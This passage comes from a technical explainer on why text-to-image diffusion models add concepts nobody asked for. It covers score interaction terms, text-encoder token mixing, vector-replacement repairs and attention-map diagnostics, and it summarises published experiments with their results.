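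Jeong and Lee tested the idea by teaching Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 new concepts, such as "sks castle", a made-up name that the models learned from photographs of Neuschwanstein. They built five training sets of 120 images each, from sets of nearly identical images to sets of fairly varied ones, and trained only the U-Net. They did the same for a mountain site (Machu Picchu) and an arena (the Colosseum). They then paired each new concept with ordinary objects in 100 prompts, such as "A sks castle with a fountain nearby", using both word orders and ten images per prompt.

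A vision-language model answered five yes-or-no questions about the presence of each concept. With $C_1$ "yes" answers for the castle and $C_2$ for the fountain, the dominance score is

$$100\times\frac{C_1\,(5-C_2)}{25}.$$

A clear castle without a fountain scores 100, and a picture that clearly shows both scores 0. Scores tended to rise as the training pictures became more alike. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of concept and model; the exception was the arena in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The experiment varied the training pictures and kept the prompts fixed, so this is good evidence of a causal effect, at least for concepts added by fine-tuning.

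The case is weaker for concepts a model learned in its original training. Jeong and Lee also collected 300 prompts in which a landmark, a fictional character or an artist's style dominates an everyday object. In LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, the median distance between two pictures of the same landmark was 0.31, compared with 0.47 for everyday objects. But pictures associated with the same artist also had a median distance of 0.47, so low variety can't explain why artists' styles dominate.

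The imbalance appears in the U-Net's cross-attention at the first denoising step, where the dominant word had the largest weight in the examined layers for 84% of the 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 54% in version 2.1. Attention to the other word then faded within a few steps. Strengthening attention to the weak word and reducing attention to the strong one early on lowered the average dominance score only from 80.1 to 74.8.

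Switching off individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, didn't trace the dominance to a single source either. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, switching off at least one head reduced the dominance for 45% of the prompts, compared with only 12% in version 2.1. Switching off two or three heads together mostly spoiled the image in version 1.4 and changed little in version 2.1.

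Jeong and Lee measured missing objects but not added ones. When a model has learned a concept from uniform pictures, it may well add the concept's usual surroundings to the image, such as mountains behind the castle or a glass around the coke. Counting such surroundings at each of the five levels of variety would test this.

### The interaction term

The probability explanation starts with the score, which a denoiser estimates. The score of an image $x$ is the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla\log p(x)$, and points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest. The denoiser's noise prediction is an estimate of the score multiplied by a negative factor that depends on the noise level.

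Let $a$ stand for "the description mentions a zebra" and $b$ for "the description mentions a street". By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid a)=\frac{p(x)\,p(a\mid x)}{p(a)},\qquad p(x\mid a,b)=\frac{p(x)\,p(a,b\mid x)}{p(a,b)}.$$

Now define the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p(a,b\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)}.$$

Replacing $p(a,b\mid x)$ with $r(x)\,p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x\mid a,b)=\log p(x\mid a)+\log p(x\mid b)-\log p(x)+\log r(x)+\text{constant}.$$

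The constant doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid a,b)=\nabla\log p(x\mid a)+\nabla\log p(x\mid b)-\nabla\log p(x)+\nabla\log r(x).$$

The score for both words is therefore the sum of their separate scores, minus the unconditional score (which the sum counts twice), plus an interaction term. *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies $\log r$ as the pointwise mutual information between the two concepts given the image. $\log r$ is positive if, given the image, the two descriptions are more likely to hold together than they would be if they were independent, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if they are independent.

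$I$, the interaction measured by counting images, can be nonzero even when the interaction term is zero. In the earlier example, each word multiplies the odds of a crossing by six and $I$ was 0.24. In the simplest case, a constant $r$ produces exactly that pattern. The separate scores alone can therefore produce a crossing if each word makes it somewhat more probable.

One way to investigate is to leave the interaction term out. A method called composable diffusion, which Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steer Away From Mode Collisions*, runs the denoiser on each concept separately and combines the predictions:

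$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}+\lambda_1(\epsilon_a-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}})+\lambda_2(\epsilon_b-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

The text encoder processes the two words separately, so it can't mix their meanings either. If the third concept still appears at the usual rate, neither the mixing nor the interaction term is needed to explain it. If it disappears, at least one of them probably contributed, although the change of method may also have altered the image in other ways.

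### Noise and guidance

The interaction term is often zero for a clean image. Whether a sharp photograph contains a zebra is clear from the image alone, so learning that it also contains a street adds no information about the zebra. For a picture with both, all three probabilities in $r$ are 1, so $\log r$ is 0.

During generation, however, the denoiser works on a noisy latent $x_t$ that could still become many different clean images $x_0$. Its probabilities are averages over those images. Even if the two descriptions are independent given each clean image,

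$$r_t(x_t)=\frac{\mathbb E\left[p(a\mid x_0)\,p(b\mid x_0)\mid x_t\right]}{\mathbb E\left[p(a\mid x_0)\mid x_t\right]\;\mathbb E\left[p(b\mid x_0)\mid x_t\right]},$$

and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

Suppose a latent could become any of 100 equally likely pictures, of which 20 show a zebra and 40 show a street. If the two were independent, 8 pictures would show both. If only 2 do, because zebras rarely stand in streets, $r_t$ is 0.25 and its logarithm is about −1.4. This invented example shows how a dependence in the training data can return as soon as the image is uncertain.

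The interaction term pushes towards latents with a higher $r_t$. If most training captions that contained both "zebra" and "street" described zebra crossings, $r_t$ could be highest for latents that could still become an image of a crossing, and the term would then push towards one. This explanation is a conjecture. The example also shows why the term can remain nonzero even on clean images, since a photograph of a crossing may be captioned with or without the word "zebra".

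Guidance amplifies the interaction term along with everything else the prompt contributes. With a guidance scale $s$, the guided score is

$$\nabla\log p(x)+s\left[\nabla\log p(a\mid x)+\nabla\log p(b\mid x)+\nabla\log r(x)\right].$$

At a given noise level, this has the same effect as raising $r$ to the power $s$. If $r$ is twice as high for one kind of image as for another, a scale of 5 turns that factor of 2 into 32.

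### When adding scores works

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, showed when the separate scores are sufficient. Their main condition is that each concept controls its own part of the image, everything else follows a common background, and all the parts are independent. An object in the lower left corner and another in the upper right nearly satisfy this condition. Bradley and colleagues proved that when it holds, adding the scores gives the correct combination at every noise level, and that an ordinary sampler can generate it.

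Many concepts, such as an oil-painting style, don't occupy their own region of the image. Bradley and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for these concepts. If some reversible transformation turns images into features that meet the condition, adding the scores still defines the correct combination of clean images. But the sampler may not reach it, because diffusion adds noise to the pixels rather than to those features, and adding noise before combining generally gives a different result from adding it afterward. The order doesn't matter for some transformations, including rotations of the pixel space, and the stronger theorem still holds for these rotations.

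Their examples fit the theory. On SDXL, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked as intended, while adding those for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse", which both determine the subject, gave unexpected results. The choice of baseline also mattered. In a simple world of geometric objects, adding scores relative to an empty scene placed several objects correctly, but using the unconditional model as the baseline often produced too few objects, and sometimes none. A zebra and a street may both affect stripes and the ground, so the condition probably fails for them. The theory then doesn't guarantee that they will combine correctly, but it doesn't predict a zebra crossing either.

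Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, measured the interaction in models that they trained on coloured handwritten digits. They varied which pairs of colour and digit the training set contained, then compared the joint score with the sum of the separate scores:

| Colour and digit pairs in training | Correct images, joint score | Correct images, summed scores | Measured dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
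| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

The last column shows how far the model's $p(a,b\mid x)$ departs from $p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)$. The paper calls it a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which normally can't exceed 1, so only the order of the values is safe to interpret. Colour and digit were more strongly dependent in the model when their pairings in the training data were more uneven, which links the interaction term to that data. Some dependence remained even when every pair was equally common.

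In the same paper, Gaudi and colleagues trained a model on celebrity photographs that included no smiling men, then asked for smiling men and strengthened the smile. With the standard methods, the faces also acquired long hair and earrings, which had not been requested. Adding a penalty on the interaction term during training largely prevented this, so the smile could be strengthened without changing the rest of the face. But even with the penalty, the model produced a smiling man in only 8.6% of images when asked for one directly, compared with 2.5% without it.

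In another experiment, summing the scores improved the results. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained models to draw two digits side by side and tested them on eight pairs missing from training. Their diffusion model made 323 errors with the joint score and 171 with the summed scores. A flow-matching model, the family to which FLUX.1 belongs, made 158 errors with the joint score and 99 with the summed scores. Bradley and colleagues' condition may explain the difference, because the two digits occupy separate halves of the image, whereas a digit and its colour share the same pixels.

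Doan and colleagues also tried using the summed scores for only part of the generation process. In the diffusion model, using them for the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%. In the flow-matching model, the best results came from using them between 10% and 25% of the way through, which raised accuracy by only about one point from 94.2%. These results fit the idea that interactions matter most before the image's content is settled, though pairs of digits are much simpler than street scenes.

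Some of the interaction is useful, so removing it everywhere would be a mistake. In *Steer Away From Mode Collisions*, Dutta and colleagues suggest that images go wrong when they fit one concept too well. For "a cat and a dog", for example, the model may produce a large cat and a barely visible dog. *TILT* therefore steers SDXL towards images that fit the whole prompt better than its parts, a target that includes a higher $\log r$. On one set of prompts, this raised a text-agreement score from 0.39 to 0.52, although a simpler change to guidance reached 0.51. A repair for the zebra prompt has to remove the crossing while keeping whatever helps the model put the animal in the street.

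### Overlapping directions

Two requested concepts could also produce a third through addition inside the network. For example, a network might represent concepts as directions in a plane, with a crossing at $c=(1,0)$, a zebra at $a=(0.6,0.8)$ and a street at $b=(0.6,-0.8)$. It adds the vectors for everything the prompt requests, takes the dot product of the sum with each concept's direction, and draws every concept whose dot product is at least 1.

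| Request | Sum | Reading for crossing | Reading for zebra | Reading for street | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 | Zebra |
| Street | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1 | Street |
| Both | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Crossing |

The requests for a zebra and a street each contribute 0.6 to the crossing, which is too little alone. Together they contribute 1.2, which is enough for it to appear. The zebra and the street partly cancel each other, so both fall to 0.72 and neither appears. The image therefore contains only a crossing, which nobody requested. FLUX.1 similarly produced a picture of a zebra crossing without a zebra. The numerical example illustrates a possibility and is not evidence that any image model works this way.

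Which concepts appear depends on the angle $\theta$ that the zebra and street directions each make with the crossing direction, on opposite sides of it. The combined readings are $2\cos\theta$ for the crossing and $2\cos^2\theta$ for each requested object. With a threshold of 1, all three appear when $\theta$ is at most 45 degrees, only the crossing appears when it is more than 45 and at most 60 degrees, and nothing appears at larger angles. In the example, $\theta$ is about 53 degrees, so only the crossing appears.

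Such large overlaps are unlikely to arise by chance in a real model. The CLIP encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion uses vectors with 768 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04. An overlap of 0.6 would have to come from training, for example because zebras and crossings both have stripes.

The explanation is testable. If it is right, a crossing feature should be partly active for "zebra" alone and for "street" alone, even when neither image shows a crossing. If the model instead responds to the two words only as a pair, the feature should stay near zero unless the prompt contains both.

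### Drawing what the training images lacked

Learned co-occurrence can only introduce things that were in the training images. A stricter test of composition is to remove a kind of content from those images and see whether the model still produces it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran this test for unsafe content such as violence, nudity and weapons. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model from scratch on different image collections and used a classifier, LlavaGuard, to flag unsafe images in both the training data and the model's output.

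| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged | 26.4% |
| 1.2% flagged, the original share | 20.6% |
| None flagged by LlavaGuard | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real photographs, none flagged by LlavaGuard | 23.1% |

The first four collections consisted of AI-generated pictures. The high rates came from adversarial prompts, which made up 9,000 of the 10,000 test prompts and were meant to elicit unsafe images. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe outputs, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. The experiment therefore tests whether composition can supply concepts missing from the training images, not how often ordinary users encounter them. Many adversarial prompts also ask for the unsafe content, so some of the unsafe outputs were requested.

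Unsafe images that the filter missed could explain part of the result. Of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to account for the unsafe outputs, though it may account for a few percentage points, since a flagged share of 1.2% added four. The strictest filter lowered the unsafe-output rate by three points, but that difference is uncertain, because retraining the model on the LlavaGuard-filtered collection with different random seeds gave average rates from 14.5% to 19.3%. The measured rate also depends on the classifier. For the 16.6% model, the other three gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3% on the same outputs.

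The text encoder, which learned about unsafe subjects from its own training data, also contributes. Replacing ordinary CLIP with SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the rate from 14.7% to 9.6%.

But deleting one "unsafe" direction from the encoder's output didn't remove the problem. This direction was the difference between the average vectors of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts. On 256 test prompts with 16 seeds each, the unsafe rate was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.1 points, so the results show no sign of a fall. This rules out a single direction as the main cause, but the unsafe meaning could still be spread over many directions or depend on how words combine.

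Friedrich and colleagues conclude, mainly by elimination, that the image generator can assemble unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. They don't trace a particular image back to its parts. The differences between categories are at least compatible with their conclusion. The model trained without flagged images produced 70% as many violent pictures as the one trained with 9.6% flagged images, but only 53% as many pictures with nudity. A fight needs only people and objects that safe pictures also contain, whereas a naked body is harder to piece together from clothed ones.

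The same prompt could also give different results with different seeds. Of the 256 prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe image in 16 tries, 40% produced one with some seeds, and 2% produced one every time. A single safe image is therefore poor evidence that a model can't produce a concept, even when the concept was absent from its training images.

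## Finding and repairing errors in the text encoder

The text encoder finishes before the first denoising step, so a diagnosis can begin by checking whether the encoder's output already contains the unrequested concept. If the vector for "zebra" represents a pedestrian crossing, the denoiser receives a wrong description, and that vector needs repair. If the vectors represent only an animal and a street, the crossing comes from a later stage. Each T5 vector in FLUX.1 has 4,096 numbers, too many for a person to interpret by reading them, but the image model can draw a picture from a single vector to show what it represents.

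### Drawing one word at a time

Kaplan and colleagues do this by patching, which means replacing internal vectors with vectors from another run:

1. Encode the whole prompt, which gives a vector $h_i$ for each token.
2. Encode a second prompt of the same length that contains only padding, the filler token that brings every prompt to a fixed length. This gives the vectors $p_i$.
3. Choose the tokens to examine and replace all the others with padding vectors. With $m_i=1$ for a chosen token and $m_i=0$ for any other, the new sequence is

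$$v_i=m_i\,h_i+(1-m_i)\,p_i .$$

4. Generate images from the patched sequence.

The encoder processes the whole prompt before the other words' vectors are removed, so the kept vectors still contain any information they took from those words. Using this method, the researchers found that the vector for "pool" from the prompt "a pool by a table" produces an image of a pool table, while the one from "a pool by a chair" produces a swimming pool. Only the last noun differs between the prompts, so "table" must have changed the vector for "pool" inside the encoder.

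An item often covers several tokens, and they don't contribute equally. Of the three tokens in "pelican", only "lic" produces the bird. In FLUX-schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, 89% of items had at least one token that could produce the whole item, but 52% of the tokens in longer items could not. A test that keeps just one token can miss the concept, so it is safer to keep all of an item's tokens.

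The padding vectors come from an earlier method in *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025). They contain nothing from the prompt but look like normal encoder output. When padding was encoded together with a prompt, it carried much of the prompt's meaning in two models whose developers had trained the encoder for image generation, but almost none in Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose encoders stayed fixed during training.

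FLUX.1 receives CLIP's pooled vector in addition to the token vectors, and the pooled vector could also bring in the concept. A control for this is to replace every token vector with padding and keep the pooled vector. If crossings still appear, the token vectors are not needed to explain them. Stable Diffusion 3 joins CLIP and T5 vectors into one sequence, as *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes, so each word has to be patched in both parts.

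### How often items mix

To measure mixing in ordinary prompts, Kaplan and colleagues took 1,053 prompts from two standard benchmarks. They generated images of each item twice, once from its vectors in the full prompt and once from the item encoded alone. A vision-language model then checked whether another item from the prompt appeared only in the first case. On FLUX-schnell this happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. Information moved backward along the prompt about as often as forward, as expected from T5.

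Some of these pairs belong together, such as "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man". Excluding them left 6.5%. Both figures are rough, because the automatic judge's labels differed from people's labels in about a fifth of the cases in a small check.

Neither figure measures how often the encoder introduces an unrequested zebra crossing, because the judge checked only for things the prompt named.

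### Where the selected failures arise

The researchers built a separate set of prompts for unrequested meanings. They started with 30 of the ambiguous prompts that Rassin and colleagues had written for DALL·E 2, and GPT-4o suggested more. People kept only those whose context settled the meaning, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium". From these, the researchers kept the 110 for which the model had still drawn the wrong meaning.

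The ambiguous item in each prompt was encoded twice, once within the full prompt and once with only its modifiers, as in "bats fly". In 93% of cases, the item's vectors from the full prompt produced an image of the wrong meaning while those from the separate encoding produced the right one, so the error was already present in the encoder's output.

The 93% covers only prompts that contained a word with a second meaning and had already failed, so it doesn't apply to unrequested concepts in general. "Zebra" has a second meaning of this kind, since it can also refer to a crossing. But PixArt puts flames behind an opera singer even though no word in such a prompt is another name for fire. It is unknown whether errors like this also start in the encoder.

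An ambiguous word can also cause errors when no other word in the prompt affects it. Kaskov and colleagues used one-word prompts, and some images still showed two meanings of the word. Citing earlier work, they report that CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings. Across their 11 models, the rate of doubled meanings was unrelated to the size of the text encoder, so a larger encoder is not an obvious fix.

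### Replacing the faulty vector

The repair follows from the test. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" by itself and used the resulting vectors to replace those for the same words in the full prompt, leaving the other vectors unchanged. The zebra then appeared beside the bus station. Encoding "zebra" alone would lose a detail the user asked for. Replacing vectors this way doesn't require a vector for the zebra crossing, unlike methods that subtract a concept from an embedding.

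On the 110 prompts, it worked better than RAG-Diffusion, a method that gives each object its own region of the image:

| Model | Wrong meaning, no repair | With RAG-Diffusion | With replaced vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

If every error visible in a word's vectors had disappeared with those vectors, only about 7% of the prompts would still have failed on FLUX-schnell, but 14% did. Some of the wrong meaning probably reached the image by another path, such as the pooled vector or the vectors of neighbouring words.

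The percentages also measure only part of what a user wants. The judge recorded which meaning of the ambiguous word appeared, but not whether the image still included the bus station or placed the zebra to its right. The repair also requires knowing which word caused the error, although the one-word test can identify it.

The same replacement can correct a biased reading. Replacing the vectors for "runway" in "a businesswoman on a runway" with separately encoded ones turned the fashion runway into an airport runway. When the context fits more than one meaning, as in "a crane in the field", a user can choose the bird or the machine and insert a vector encoded with that meaning. On a small set of ambiguous words, this gave the chosen meaning in 95% of images.

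### Testing a closed model

Google doesn't give outsiders access to the internal vectors of Nano Banana, so Kaplan and colleagues had to compare whole images. They paired each of the 110 prompts with a version that had a neutral context, such as a football stadium instead of the baseball stadium. They counted a leak when the neutral prompt produced the intended meaning and the original did not. This happened for 26% of the prompts, and for 42% of those where the ambiguous word came after the misleading context.

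They take this as evidence that leakage in the encoder is a general property of current systems. The order effect fits an encoder that passes information only forward, but images alone can't show where in the model the meaning changed. The comparison with FLUX is also uneven, because the prompts were chosen because the open models failed on them. Nano Banana might well have failed on prompts that were left out.

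### T5, Gemma and CLIP

The one-word test works better on some encoders than on others. Kaplan and colleagues repeated it on SANA, which uses Google's language model Gemma as its encoder, and on SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP.

| | T5 (FLUX-schnell) | Gemma (SANA) | CLIP (SDXL-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of information | Both ways | Forward only | Forward only |
| Token that usually draws the item | Varies | Last token of the item | Last token, if any |
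| Items that no single token can draw | 11% | At most 11% | 55% |
| Pairs of items with mixing | 10.65% | 17.45% | Not reported |

In CLIP, much of the prompt's meaning collects in the token that marks the end of the text, because CLIP's training matches this token with the picture. Images generated from this token alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt.

The end token complicates both the test and the repair. Replacing it with padding removes much of the information the denoiser normally uses, so the image may show nothing recognisable even if the kept word's vector is wrong. If an engineer replaces only the vectors for "zebra", the end token may still encode a crossing.

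Changing the word order can help test whether the encoder causes the error. In the bus station prompt, the misleading context comes after the zebra, so of the three encoders, only T5 can mix it into the zebra's vector. If moving the context to the front makes the error more common with a forward-only encoder, it is more likely that mixing in the encoder causes the error, though the new order may also affect the denoiser.

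This matters for newer systems, many of which use language models that pass information only forward. Switching to these models isn't clearly an improvement. In *i1* (2026), Zeng, Luo and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which T5Gemma encoders gave better results overall than Qwen's forward-only models. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also found that last-layer vectors from forward-only models worked less well than T5's.

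### Pictures from inside the encoder

Patching at the encoder's output shows that a vector is wrong, but not at which layer the error arose. An older method, *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by stopping the encoder after an intermediate layer, applying its final normalisation step and passing the result to the denoiser. Repeating this every few layers produces a series of pictures of the whole prompt as the encoder processes it.

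The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In DeepFloyd, single objects became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only between layers 20 and 24. Early layers often contained the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, the image from layer 20 showed clouds as frosting, and only the image from the last layer showed the cake on the cloud.

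The encoders also differed in which of two nouns emerged first. In CLIP it was usually the noun that came first in the prompt, whereas in T5 it was more often the noun on which the other depended grammatically, regardless of word order.

About 80% of the simple prompts that failed had produced a correct picture at some earlier layer, which suggests that later layers can spoil a good representation. This figure is somewhat generous, however, because a correct picture at any of several layers counted.

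Other errors were present at every layer the researchers examined. With "a black bird and a green bear", for example, the bear was always black, and they suspect that the familiar phrase "black bear" caused this. In such a case, earlier layers contain no correct version to recover, but encoding "a green bear" separately at least removes the word "black".

An early layer's vector may already contain the right information even when the picture generated from it is poor. The denoiser learned from the encoder's final output, so it may be unable to use intermediate vectors.

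### Relations stored in object words

A vector can also contain information that a picture of one word doesn't reveal. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". With T5 as the encoder, hiding the relation words from the denoiser hardly affected the result, but hiding the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour pairings and positions by about 50%.

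The reason is that T5 had already combined several items in the vector for the second shape. Wang and colleagues approximated that vector as a sum:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape 2}}\approx V_{\text{shape 2}}+V_{\text{colour 2}}+V_{\text{shape 1}}+V_{\text{relation}}.$$

The sum accounted for 73% of the variation in the vectors. The test of whether the denoiser used the relation part was to subtract the vector for "lower left" and add three times the vector for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

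This need not conflict with the finding that most items stay separate in T5, because Kaplan and colleagues looked for a second object in the image, and "to the left of" is not an object. An image generated from "circle" alone can look normal even if the vector also encodes where the circle belongs.

Replacing the zebra's vector with one encoded outside the prompt may therefore remove the crossing but also put the zebra in the wrong place, because the new vector contains no information about the zebra's position. In these small models, the second object's vectors contained more information about the spatial relation than the first's, so replacing the bus station's vectors would be riskier than replacing the zebra's.

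The arrangement is also fragile. Adding "the" before the second object lowered the accuracy of spatial relations from 81% to 50% with T5, while accuracy with CLIP stayed at about 77%. The models had not seen "the" in that position during training, which may exaggerate the effect, but the result is still a good reason to keep even the small words the same in challenge and control prompts. The evidence from a full-sized model is more limited. In PixArt-Sigma, only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. The researchers tested the effect of hiding words in only one prompt, where most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns.

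### Reading the results

For the zebra and the street, the full test compares images from each word's vectors in the full prompt with images from the word encoded alone. It needs several seeds. The main outcomes are:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A word draws a crossing when encoded in the full prompt, but not when encoded alone | The encoder mixed the meanings | Replace the word's vectors and generate the full scene |
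| A word draws a crossing even when encoded alone | The word has that association by itself | Rephrase it or insert a vector for the intended meaning |
| Neither word draws a crossing, but the full prompt does | The concept arises later or takes another path | Encode the words separately and combine their vectors |
| Crossings appear with every token vector replaced by padding | The pooled vector carries the concept, or the model adds it by default | Replace the pooled vector as well |
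| The images show nothing recognisable | No conclusion, especially with CLIP | Use the replacement test instead |

The replacement test gives stronger evidence than an image generated from one word alone, because the denoiser receives a nearly normal prompt. If replacing the zebra's vectors makes crossings much rarer while the zebra and the street remain, those vectors contributed to the error. If the street disappears too, the result is unclear.

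Even a visible fault in the encoder's output doesn't guarantee that the best repair is there. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, predicted the vector for a whole prompt, $h$, from the vectors for its parts and measured the error of the prediction $\hat h$:

$$R=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

A score based mainly on $R$ perfectly separated common combinations, such as a red pizza, from rare ones, such as a blue pizza. Some of this separation may come from fitting the prediction on the common prompts. But among the rare prompts, higher scores also correlated with more failures in the images.

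Wu and Summa then trained small adapters to make the vectors of rare prompts more like those of common ones. On six prompts, this reduced the error in the vectors but made the objects' colours less accurate. Changing cross-attention in the denoiser raised the share of correctly coloured pixels by 2.7 percentage points. Six prompts are too few for a general conclusion, and the task was to draw a requested colour rather than to remove an unrequested object. The result does show why a repair should be judged by the images it produces and not by how normal the vectors look.

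If the encoder's output seems clean but the image is wrong, the next step is to encode "a zebra" and "a street" separately, join their vectors into one sequence and run the denoiser once. This prevents the words from mixing in the encoder, though in FLUX.1 the pooled vector should also come from a neutral prompt. If zebra crossings still appear at the same rate, they must come from the denoiser or from the words' own associations. If composable diffusion, which also keeps the words apart in the denoiser, removes the crossings, the denoiser probably produced them by processing the words together.

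When an object is missing from an image, the failure often occurs after the text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues examined items that the model could not draw from any token's vector. When they used T5's own decoder to turn the items' vectors back into text, the description was correct in 67% of cases. The vectors for "tuba", for example, produced a description of a musical instrument, although the model failed to draw one. In these cases, the encoder had represented the item adequately, but the image generator had not used the information.

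In models with joint attention, meaning can also move into tokens that carried almost none at the encoder's output. *Padding Tone* found this in FLUX, where images generated from the padding positions alone came to resemble the normal image during denoising. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found something similar in Qwen-Image, whose encoder wraps the prompt in fixed chat-message markers. Replacing the closing markers' vectors with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the image almost unchanged. But inside the denoiser, the same markers took in the object's identity from the forming image and helped maintain it.

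## Locating a concept inside the image generator

If the token vectors show no sign of a zebra crossing but the image still contains one, the next place to look is the denoiser. The crossing enters there at some layer, step and set of image positions, and no single tool finds all three. An attention map takes the least compute, since it needs only one run of the model. A sparse autoencoder takes the most, since it must be trained on activations from tens or hundreds of thousands of images.

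### Attention maps

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 maps for every word in the prompt. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, reduced such maps to one per word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every map to the size of the image and adds them up. If $F_k^{(\ell,h,t)}(x,y)$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ in layer $\ell$, head $h$ and step $t$, the total is

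$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{\ell,h,t}F_k^{(\ell,h,t)}(x,y).$$

To get an outline, DAAM keeps the positions where the total reaches a set share of its maximum. A share of 40% worked best.

Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on 200 Stable Diffusion 2.0 images in which they had marked the objects by hand. They measured intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. For common objects, DAAM averaged 0.65, compared with 0.20 for marking the whole image as the object and 0.84 for the best model trained on hand-drawn outlines. On the half of the images whose prompts had randomly swapped nouns, DAAM still reached 0.61. A word's map is therefore a decent guide to where the object it names appears.

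The maps also show that the attention for adjectives extended well beyond the objects they describe. When Tang and colleagues fixed the layout and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew one animal or the other but not both. The maps of closely related nouns like these overlapped more than those of unrelated nouns.

Adding up all the heads hides differences between them. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) first scored each head in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics. While the model generated random images, they compared the head's queries with the keys of one word per concept and gave a point to the concept that received the most attention. They then averaged only the 30 heads with the highest scores for animals.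 On 100 animal pictures, the overlap with automatically drawn outlines rose from 0.754 with all the heads to 0.777. The gain depended on using 30 heads, a number the researchers chose using the same kind of animal pictures. With 20 or 40 heads and the same threshold, the overlap fell to 0.700 or 0.741, lower than with all the heads.

The example of an ambiguous word is more useful for diagnosis. Given "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The attention map for "mouse" from all heads covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the electronics heads covered only the device. This separates two senses of a word that share a single token, though one example doesn't establish how often the method works.

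The prompt doesn't mention the zebra crossing, so the crossing has no token. An engineer can only check whether the attention map for "zebra" or "street" covers the painted bars. Park and colleagues score attention heads using words that are not in the prompt, which suggests a workaround. One could compute where "crossing" would attract attention without passing its value vector to the image. Nobody seems to have tried this on unrequested concepts.

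### Where a word is read and what it changes

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* that even a clear attention map can mislead. They used Stable Diffusion 2 to classify existing pictures by adding noise to a picture, having the denoiser predict that noise under several candidate prompts, and choosing the prompt with the smallest error. They also ran a single denoising step under each prompt and compared the result with the original picture to see which parts the prompt would change.

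One picture showed a carrot and an eggplant. The attention for "carrot" moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object", and returned to the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object". The researchers repeated the test on pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, and the attention again followed the colour named in the prompt.

The denoiser mainly altered the eggplant in pictures with natural colours, whether the prompt described the carrot as orange, purple or green, but mainly altered the carrot in pictures with unnatural colours. The attention pattern was nearly identical in both sets, so the attention map could not have been used to predict which vegetable would change more.

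In the zebra prompt, a map of "zebra" that covers the painted bars is a reason to investigate the word, but the model may be using "zebra" there only because the bars are already striped. If the map covers only the animal, the word could still have contributed to the bars, since the vector for "street" may carry some of the meaning of "zebra".

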